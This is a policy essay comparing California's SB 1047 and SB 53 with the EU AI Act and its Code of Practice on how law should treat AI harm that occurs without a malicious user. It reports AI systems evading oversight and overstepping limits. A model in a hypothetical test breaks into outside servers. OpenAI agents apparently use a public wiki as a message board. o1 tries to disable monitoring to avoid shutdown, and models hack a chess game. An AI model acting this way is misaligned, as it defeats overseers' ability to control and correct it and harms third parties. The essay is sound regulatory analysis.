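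The reporting duty had no exception for tests, although the ban on using a dangerous model did. That exception makes sense because a developer can hardly find out whether a model is dangerous without running it. During testing, the developer would still have needed its protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The protocol had to deal with the risks of "developing and operating" models, so the developer could not have left testing out of it. But the bill didn't specifically require engineers to keep a model under test away from other people's computers. A court would have had to decide whether reasonable care against critical harm required that.

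### From hazardous capability to reasonable care

The bill's early drafts were better suited to misuse. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, the central term was "hazardous capability", defined as a model's capability "to be used to enable" a listed harm in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model. The list already included $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, but the definition treated the model as a tool that someone uses.

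The March version was also inconsistent about who the wrongdoer might be. A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability had to hold off training if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself," might use that capability to cause critical harm. The corresponding rule for releasing a model mentioned only an individual.

In June the Assembly committee rewrote the bill around the risk that a model would cause or enable a critical harm, and dropped the comparison with what a person could do without the model. The committee warned that under the old wording, the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the model's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

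That comparison is useful for assessing misuse, because a model that repeats a recipe anyone can find in a library adds little to a poisoner's abilities. It isn't relevant when nobody intended the harm, because nobody would have looked for another way to cause it. The final text kept a narrower exemption for harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Of all the amendments, this one did the most to make the bill suit harm without a bad actor.

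Other amendments lowered the standard that developers had to meet. Under the original bill, a company seeking an exemption for its model had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explained that a later version required only "reasonable assurance". The June amendments removed the exemption, and the August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill.

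Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he defined reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the situation. He wrote that the bill switched to this standard because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm.

The unpredictability of models was a reason both to put duties on developers and to make those duties milder. The two fit together if the law aims to make companies take precautions, not guarantee safety. But a careful company would not have broken this law if its model caused a catastrophe that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Whether the company had taken enough care would have depended partly on the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, and how the protocol compared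 with those of its competitors.

### Shutdown and altered models

The shutdown duty caused more alarm than almost anything else in the bill. Critics called it a "kill switch" and feared it would require developers of open-weight models to be able to disable copies on other people's computers. An early version covered copies on machines belonging to the developer or to a computing-cluster operator, and its exception for some licensed models was hard to follow. The June amendments limited the duty for copies and modified versions to those "controlled by a developer", but did not apply that limit to the original model.

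In an August letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected that the duty therefore still applied to every covered model, even those the developer did not control. Wiener had denied this, but the firm had a point about the wording at the time. The final text added "controlled by a developer" after the model as well.

The amendment removed a requirement that developers could not meet, but it also made the bill less protective. If a published model later turned out to be misaligned, its developer could shut down only its own copies, which falls well short of the termination obligation that Russell proposed. For open-weight models, the bill had to rely on developers taking care before publication.

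The bill was less clear about who would be responsible once someone else had changed a model. It extended a developer's duties to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A company that fine-tuned a model beyond both thresholds became the developer of the new version. Otherwise, the original developer was meant to stay responsible.

The Assembly committee doubted that this was workable, because a small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's guidance indicated that the change begins after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 *tokens*, the fragments of words that such models process. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the bill held the first developer responsible until someone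 else had spent nearly a third of the minimum computing power for a covered model on further training. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote, and it let a state agency revise the threshold later.

The August amendments added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Calvin explained that anyone who spent less would have no obligations, which protected small firms and hobbyists. He also considered a bad actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. The original developer might be liable if the harm had depended on its model, but not if the bad actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, because then the developer would not have "materially enabled" the harm.

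The bill's definition of a derivative covered copies fine-tuned with computing power below the threshold if that computing power cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy altered for $500 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, which was probably a mistake. The developer might still have been liable, because its protocol had to describe how tests would address later modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards". A company that ignored how cheaply others could remove its model's safeguards might have failed to take reasonable care over the original.

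Calvin's test assumes that someone is trying to do harm. But a hospital might fine-tune an open-weight model on its own records and accidentally weaken the training that kept the model from tampering with other systems. In that case, there is no criminal who might have built a dangerous model some other way. A court would have to ask how much the original model contributed and whether its developer should have tested for this sort of accident. If cheap fine-tuning by well-meaning customers predictably produces such behaviour, it seems fair to expect the developer to know. If the hospital did something very unusual, it is the better party to blame, but the bill put no duty on it.

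### What supporters argued

The Assembly committee argued more plainly than Wiener did for regulating harm by the model itself. It opened its analysis with a June 2024 letter from current and former employees of AI companies, and commended the amended bill as a strong framework for oversight when people might lose control of autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". It also defended the shutdown requirement as applying to "rogue models" that developers themselves control.

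Eight weeks later Wiener was much more cautious. Representative Zoe Lofgren had complained in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks". Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that whatever one thought of "Terminator" risks, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". His examples were models that enable people to create new pathogens or facilitate huge cyberattacks on the electric grid or the banks.

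This was a fair account of the weapons clause and much of the cyberattack clause, but it hardly fits the words on unrequested behaviour. The emphasis may have had a political reason. Wiener complained that opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" who feared science fiction, and bioweapons gave him a threat that national security officials already took seriously. He could have defended the autonomous-conduct clause without mentioning human extinction, by describing a disaster on a more familiar scale, such as a model disabling a power grid while trying to complete an ordinary task. After the bill passed, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* said the bill would protect society from AI "being used" for cyberattacks and weapons, though it added that AI might "unleash automated crime".

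The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. A year earlier, Bengio had told the Senate that a powerful system might cause harm when used by someone with no malicious intent. Both men had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which the committee quoted in its analysis. The statement called for making reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, but did not specify whether people or AI systems would cause it.

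The committee also quoted a more specific open letter from 2023 that Russell had signed. The letter asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The committee cited these documents to show that many experts were worried, but neither describes how a model trained by a well-meaning company would cause such damage.

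### Anthropic's changes

In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but offered to support it in return for a list of changes. Unusually for a company in this debate, Anthropic named two kinds of catastrophic risk together: large-scale misuse and "the potential for AI systems to act autonomously in destructive ways".

Anthropic also contrasted AI developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer is not to blame, because it could not realistically have prevented this. Anthropic argued that an AI system can in principle be trained to avoid destructive behaviour and to resist being taken over for it, so its developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. This answers the objection that AI developers should be no more responsible than other toolmakers.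 The argument is even stronger when there is no bad actor, because an AI system may choose a destructive way of doing its user's work, and a laptop has no comparable tendency.

Anthropic's main request was to replace most enforcement before harm with deterrence. Companies would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not dictate its contents. If a defect in the protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the company would be more likely to be liable. Anthropic thought the science was too young for officials to know which precautions work, and that companies facing liability would find out faster.

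It recommended this approach partly because sceptics could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". But other people would bear much of that peril. A company that sincerely expects no catastrophe won't spend much to avoid liability for one, even if it is rich enough to pay. This matters more for harm without a bad actor, because a developer that is wrong about its own model may get no warning from the police or a suspicious customer.

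The Legislature accepted some of Anthropic's proposed amendments. It dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, limited most civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, and made the quality of a company's safety protocol a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care. It kept the catch-all clause in the definition of critical harm, which Anthropic considered vague, and the 72-hour reporting deadline, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. It also kept the requirement that operators of large computing clusters identify their customers.

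In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. By then, Anthropic's case for the bill rested almost entirely on misuse. It pointed to a trend towards serious misuse within one to three years and called the compliance burden feasible given the importance of "averting catastrophic misuse". It did not repeat its July remark about systems acting autonomously.

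### What opponents argued

Many opponents agreed with Andrew Ng that the law should regulate applications of AI and leave the technology alone. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that Lofgren and seven other members of California's congressional delegation wrote to Newsom that it was unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do with their products". Surman of Mozilla compared the bill to banning the production of raw materials that somebody might turn into something dangerous.

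A coalition of trade associations and think tanks objected in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse." The coalition argued that legislation could hold bad actors directly responsible for any misuse of AI. That may be right about misuse, but such legislation would not address a model that attacks a power station without being told to. The letter does not mention the bill's autonomous-conduct clause.

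The coalition touched on harm by the model itself only once, quoting research which concluded that large language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, "meaning they pose no existential threat to humanity". Even if this had been true of all future models, it would not have addressed the harm the clause covers, because a model could do $500 million of damage by using skills its developer gave it, such as writing software, in a way nobody requested.

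Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already criminalised weapons of mass destruction, bioweapons and large-scale cyberattacks, and thought the state should penalise "bad conduct" instead of targeting AI. The firm also objected that the bill covered developers "even if they never commercialize or sell their AI model publicly". It said this broke with American practice, in which regulation usually begins when a company offers a product to consumers. It noted that even strict product liability applies only to those who sell or distribute a defective product.

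The firm's description of existing law seems broadly fair, but it helps the bill's supporters. If product law applies only after a sale and criminal law requires a guilty person, neither is well suited to a model that does damage inside the company that built it. The firm was more persuasive when it warned that compliance would consume the time and money of start-ups, which lack the large legal departments of established companies. The training-cost threshold exempted most start-ups, but the firm claimed that early-stage AI start-ups routinely exceeded it.

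OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim of developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them, because state rules might weaken American competitiveness and divide scarce expertise. The only critical harms it named were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, which it thought federal security agencies should handle. This objection concerns which government should act, so it applies equally to misuse and misalignment and does not challenge placing duties on developers. OpenAI did not argue for regulating users instead.

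After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged that the bill had improved but still urged the Assembly to reject it. They thought it addressed "speculative misuse" when scams and fake pornography were already hurting people. They recommended federal controls on the physical tools needed to build weapons. Such controls are a serious alternative for bioweapons, since a terrorist with a perfect recipe still needs equipment and materials, but they offer no protection from a cyberattack, whether a person or a model starts it.

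Lofgren's objection about evidence was harder to answer. She had argued in her earlier letter that developers had no standardised tests to establish confidently that a model might cause critical harm. If such tests were lacking for a model's ability to help with weapons, they were lacking at least as much for its tendency to misbehave. Uuk and colleagues later found serious weaknesses in this kind of test.

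Wiener replied that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act, and that the bill could adapt as standards developed. He cited new draft guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. As its title indicates, the guidance addressed misuse, so it was not much help with harm that models cause without being misused.

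Companies' threats to leave had some precedent in Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in the EU, which both Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz cited. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, and doubted that companies would give up the world's fifth-largest economy.

### Newsom's two objections

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the idea that only the federal government should deal with such risks. His reasons for the veto were narrower and included the size of the models covered and where people use them.

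In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that the bill focused on the most expensive models and might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could prove equally or more dangerous. His objection was that the bill covered too little, and the obvious remedy was to extend it to dangerous small models. The veto instead left the large models uncovered as well.

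Size was a crude measure of a model's danger, but that objection is stronger against rules on misuse than against rules on harm without a bad actor. A small model that only designs proteins might help somebody make a toxin, but it is unlikely to break into a server unprompted. To do that, a model needs a fairly general ability to plan and to use computers, and in 2024 the models with the most of that ability were generally among the largest.

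The bill's threshold would also have become a cruder measure of danger over time. It covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, so it would have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper. The blogger thezvi warned in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) that the price of 10^26 operations would probably fall below $100 million that year. Better training methods would also make uncovered models stronger. A company that found a cheaper way to build an equally capable model would have escaped the bill without making the model any safer. The Assembly committee recognised part of this problem and thought the Legislature might one day need to lower the cost threshold. Newsom was right on this point, but it was a reason to amend the bill rather than veto it.

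His other objection was that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He was objecting that the bill covered too much. Extending it to small models would have strengthened this objection, so it needs a different reply.

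Part of the reply is that the bill required the developer to write a protocol and test the model, rather than regulating each function separately. A restaurant that used the model to translate its menu had no duties. Another part is that some harm without a bad actor can occur before a model is deployed. If an unreleased model breaks out of a test, nobody has yet decided whether to use it in a hospital or a restaurant, so a law based on high-risk uses would apply too late.

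Newsom was partly right, since the damage a misaligned model does depends partly on where people use it, and a deployer may know things about its own network that the developer does not. This is a good reason to give deployers of risky systems their own duties, but not to exempt the developer, which could find the misalignment in testing before thousands of deployers had to deal with it.

Newsom also wanted to base regulation on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with his refusal to wait for a catastrophe, unless the state can collect evidence in the meantime. The bill's audits, published protocols and incident reports would have supplied some of that evidence. Newsom called for "severe consequences for bad actors", but he did not discuss what the law should do when AI causes harm without a bad actor.

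TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported that the state would instead convene a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop "workable guardrails". Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. In 2025 he introduced SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

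## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal treated AI systems much as EU law treats lifts or toys, as products that must be safe for their intended purpose, and it sorted them by use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, would have had to test and document them before sale. Companies would have had to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot. Most other software would have faced no new rules.

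A model that can draft a contract, debug software and tutor a child has no single intended purpose, so it fitted this scheme badly. A start-up that built a recruitment tool on another company's model would have been responsible for the tool, while the model's developer might have had no duties. In 2023 the European Parliament tried to close this gap with separate rules for developers of *foundation models*, as people then called general-purpose models.

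### The three-country paper

France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, when negotiations on the Act were almost over. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they insisted that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", arguing that the inherent risks lay in how people apply AI systems. Andrew Ng made much the same argument against SB 1047 the following year.

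The three governments did want "mandatory self-regulation", in which each developer would publish a model card describing its model's capabilities, limits and intended use, along with the results of bias studies and security tests. A European body could check the cards. The EU would impose no sanctions at first but could introduce them later if developers kept breaking the transparency rules. The governments also rejected a "two-tier approach" with extra duties for some foundation models.

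They mainly wanted European companies to be able to compete. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Europe had to regulate "the applications and not the technology" to compete at the highest level, according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The paper mentioned only one danger from the models themselves, a lack of security "against abuse". It did not consider that a model might do harm nobody had asked for. A law confined to applications would also not cover the break-in during a developer's own tests.

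Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called the paper a U-turn and said a compromise based on graduated duties was now less likely. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reported that Parliament officials walked out over the attempt to change the Act's basic approach. But the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

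The Parliament got two tiers of binding duties on developers, though the result also resembles some of the three governments' ideas. The basic duties include documentation much like a model card, and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the law. The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, a delay similar to the observation period in the paper.

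### Which models and what duties

Chapter V of the Act, reproduced with its recitals by the law firm Hannes Snellman, contains the rules for general-purpose models. Article 53 covers all of them and requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". These rules have little to do with misalignment, although the wholesaler might have learned from good documentation not to give its invoice agent an administrator's password.

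The second tier covers models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047, and the Act sets no minimum training cost. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

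Fixed thresholds go out of date, as Dean Ball warned, and this one did so quickly. The experts who drafted the code of practice on safety assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. In July 2025, Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, put the number of models above the threshold at about 33. One company may have several models, so these figures overstate the gap, but estimates pointed to hundreds of such models within a few years. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

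Article 55 places four further duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay, and they must protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. The article mentions neither misuse nor misalignment, and all four duties would make sense even if criminals were the only concern.

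### Recital 110

Recital 110 in the Act's preamble says that international approaches have identified a need to pay attention to risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

The first half of that phrase covers what a person does with a model, and the second covers a model that departs from what people wanted, or misalignment. Because the recital joins the two with "or", a developer could not easily argue that a control problem matters only when a criminal exploits it. The recital also lists the risk that models copy themselves or train other models, and it includes a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors that affect how dangerous it is. According to the recital, systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model", which would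 include the months before release.

SB 1047 included unrequested behaviour in its definition of a reportable incident, whereas the EU's legislators put control problems in a recital in the Act's preamble and attributed the concern to others. The same sentence of the recital also covers weapons, hacking, discrimination, disinformation and privacy. The Act has no equivalent of SB 1047's $500 million damage threshold, though. Its closest requirement is that harm can spread "across the value chain", from the developer to the businesses and people who rely on its model. A flaw in a model with thousands of business customers clearly meets this requirement, but a company could plausibly argue that a single break-in from a developer's test machine does not.

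The Commission also spoke more openly about loss of control than Senator Wiener had. A 2025 Commission press release, quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, gave two examples of risks to safety and fundamental rights: making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and "loss of control over the model".

### The Code of Practice and its four core risks

Article 55 does not specify which tests developers must run. European standards bodies would normally fill in such details, but they take years. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, therefore organised a faster process in which 13 independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from over 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair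 of the group on governance. Both had argued in 2023 for duties on developers.

The Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs agrees to write a safety framework, look for systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether it is acceptable before going ahead. It must always examine four:

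- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*, from enabling attacks or accidents with such materials.
- *Loss of control*, from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- *Cyber offence*, from enabling large and sophisticated cyberattacks.
- *Harmful manipulation*, from enabling the strategic distortion of what large groups or important decision-makers believe or do.

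Three of the definitions use the word "enabling", which suggests a model that helps somebody. The definition of loss of control omits the word and lists causes that can arise without anyone wanting them, such as misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert and the other chairs and vice-chairs, listed "intentional modifications, or attempts to bypass safeguards" among the causes of loss of control, so a saboteur could have been the cause. It also limited the category to failures that might create large-scale threats or bring about another systemic risk. The final definition dropped both passages, so it describes harm without a bad actor more plainly than anything in SB 1047.

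The break-in during testing is a less clear case of loss of control. The engineers could still switch the model off, so they had not lost control of it in the everyday sense. But the definition lists directing, modifying and shutting down as alternatives, and the engineers had evidently failed to direct the model reliably. The Code's definition of cyber offence fits less well, because the model did not enable anybody else's attack.

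The Code's incident rules avoid this difficulty because they apply once damage has occurred. A signatory must make an initial report within two days of learning that its model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The duty to report applies whether or not anyone instructed the model to cause the harm. The company must also work out the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. It could not avoid reporting a breach by arguing, as it might have under SB 1047, that no new risk had arisen, although it might still dispute whether the breach was "serious".

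The security rules also suggest that the drafters regarded models as more than tools. Signatories must protect their models against insider threats, and the glossary's examples include hostile operations by AI models themselves, as well as by disgruntled employees and industrial spies. One danger it lists is a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.

### Capabilities and propensities

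The Code distinguishes a model's *capabilities*, or what it can do, from its *propensities*, or what it tends to do. Suppose two models are equally good at exploiting security flaws, so they get the same score on a test of hacking capabilities. When a task gets difficult, one asks for help and the other looks for a way into someone else's server. They are equally useful to a criminal who has got past their refusals, because he gives them the harmful goal. But if an honest clerk asks each model to match invoices, only the second is dangerous, because it may try to get into a server that the clerk never mentioned.

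Regulators would have little reason to care about this difference if models did only what people told them to do. The one real exception is a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which matters a great deal for misuse. The Code deals with refusals elsewhere, as a safeguard that developers can train into a model. Its list of ten propensities includes misalignment with human intent, "power-seeking", collusion with other AI systems, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. All ten can cause damage even when everyone involved is honest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrated the idea with a more familiar fault, the tendency to "hallucinate", or make up facts.

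The Code's list of propensities includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or for the legally protected interests of others. SB 1047 also compared the model with a human, but its test was whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a certain kind of crime. The Code's test is easier to apply because a tester can observe whether a model respects other people's passwords without deciding what state of mind to attribute to it.

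The Code's instruction to assess propensities leaves developers some leeway. Signatories must evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and a company might argue that "and/or" lets it choose among them. (Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet.) Companies must also divide each core risk into tiers and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must define these tiers by capabilities and "may additionally" take propensities into account. A developer could therefore comply with the Code using tiers that ignore how its model tends to behave, although its report to the AI Office would still have to describe the model's propensities.

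Putting capabilities first is sensible because a model that cannot find security flaws will not break into a server, even if it is inclined to, so a low score is good evidence of safety. Capabilities are also easier to measure than propensities, because testers can push the model to do its best. To observe a propensity, they have to give the model a chance to misbehave and see whether it does, and it may behave better if it detects the test. To address this problem, the Code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, but Uuk and colleagues doubted that the results of such tests carry over to real use.

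Capability scores become less informative as models improve, though. Once all the leading models can break into a poorly defended server, it is more useful to know which would do so unprompted. A tier system based only on capabilities would put them all in the same tier.

### Why discrimination is not a core risk

Like loss of control, discrimination by AI can happen without a bad actor. A model that marks down job applicants because of their dialect harms them even if its developer, the employer and the recruiter all wanted a fair result. The third draft of the Code nevertheless moved discrimination from the risks that companies had to assess to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", alongside privacy and freedom of expression.

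The drafters said they wanted to concentrate on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They considered the other risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the Act's chapters on AI systems, which mostly regulate uses, and the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms. In effect the drafters accepted the three governments' argument for some risks and not for others. For example, a biased model can deprive someone of a job only if an employer uses it to choose between applicants, and the Act already treats recruitment as a high-risk use.

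*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, replied that rules on AI systems cannot deal with discrimination if the fault is in the underlying model. The maker of a high-risk system has to address only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving users adequate information. If it builds a recruitment tool on another company's biased model, redesigning the tool may not remove the bias. CDT also disputed the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

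CDT's objection essentially applies Premise 3, that the developer is best placed to prevent the harm, to a smaller and more common harm than loss of control. The objection seems right about faults that only retraining can fix. The drafters have a better case where an employer can test the finished tool on its own applicants and notice that something is wrong. The final Code partly addresses the criticism by listing risks to fundamental rights among the types that signatories must draw on when they look for further systemic risks. But a company must fully analyse such a risk only if it concludes that the risk is systemic, whereas it must always analyse loss of control.

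### Models that never leave the company

The Act's duties on developers generally depend on whether they have *placed a model on the market*, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. A company does this when it sells access to a model through a website, wherever it has its headquarters, but normally not when it lets only its own engineers use the model.

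Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that the Act covers some internal use. A model that writes most of the software a company sells is arguably essential to the product. A research prototype that never contributes to anything for sale probably falls outside the Act.

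Testing is a further problem because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. On a plain reading, the Act therefore does not apply to the break-in during a developer's tests, unless a court decides that the test became "real-world" when the model escaped from it. Yet Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development. One way to reconcile the two articles is to hold that a company that releases a model must also answer for how it developed it. But the legal consequences of a break-in would then depend on whether the company later released the model, which is hard to justify to the owner of the server.

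The third draft of the Code addressed this gap by asking companies to "consider notifying" the AI Office if they put a very capable model into "significant internal use" without planning to sell it in the EU, or used one solely to develop another model for the EU market. Companies could still decide not to notify the office, and the request does not appear in the final Code's ten commitments.

The rules cover much of what happens before release. Signatories to the Code must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, and may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The glossary defines use to include the company's own. A developer must also have its safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, which may be long before the model is finished. But the full risk assessment and the report to the AI Office need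 only be completed before the model goes on the market. The Code therefore offers some protection during testing if a company means to sell the model, but if the company intends to keep it to itself, the legal basis for that protection is doubtful and the AI Office may never hear of the model.

### Signatories and enforcement

OpenAI and the French company Mistral were among the first to commit to the Code. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act, but Article 55 still applies to it. Companies that don't sign have to show the Commission that they comply in some other way, and Soder and Prović expected them to face closer scrutiny.

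The Commission's powers over these companies took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or have others test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model. Before ordering changes, the Commission normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments that then become binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

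The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay these powers. So although the Act began as a law about uses, the EU could enforce its rules on the most capable models well over a year before most of its rules on high-risk uses applied.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to use its powers. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the drafters of the safety chapter had called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100. The reporting duty, which had applied since August 2025, also did not guarantee that officials heard about incidents first. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face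 breach from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, mainly ones that were not already in informal contact with the Office. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request.

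In September the Commission had to respond to AI behaviour that apparently nobody had ordered. OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks. On September 11 Regnier told developers to get their advanced models under control and warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. For a model that is still inside the company, the Commission would instead have to use its power to order the developer to reduce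 the risk.

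## California's SB 53 and the laws that followed it

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of scholars led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to advise California on governing frontier AI. The group published its recommendations in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any particular bill, but Senator Wiener based SB 53 partly on its recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

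### Malfunction as well as malicious use

Bommasani and colleagues took three categories of risk from the first *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunction, and systemic risks such as job losses. They define a malfunction as harm that occurs when people without malicious intent use a model as intended. This is slightly narrower than harm without a bad actor, because it assumes that somebody used the model properly. It arguably excludes the case of the wholesaler that gave its invoice agent an administrator's password.

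The evidence for some of these risks was already clear in 2025, including scams, fake intimate images, bias and unreliable answers. For others, including loss of control and AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, it was growing but still disputed. A legislator who relied on this assessment could therefore not easily cite thin evidence as a reason to leave loss of control out of a law that covered bioweapons.

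Some of the evidence came from experiments on deception. In one, testers led OpenAI's o1 model to expect that someone was monitoring it and would shut it down if it pursued its goal, and in 5% of cases it tried to disable the monitoring. In another, two models that were losing at chess tried to hack the game. Bommasani and colleagues thought that these cases probably didn't show an immediate risk. But they concluded that people might struggle to control models during training and inside the company as well as after release, and they noted that biosecurity rules govern laboratory research whether or not anyone sells the result. This is a more direct argument for regulating internal use than most that supporters had made for SB 1047.

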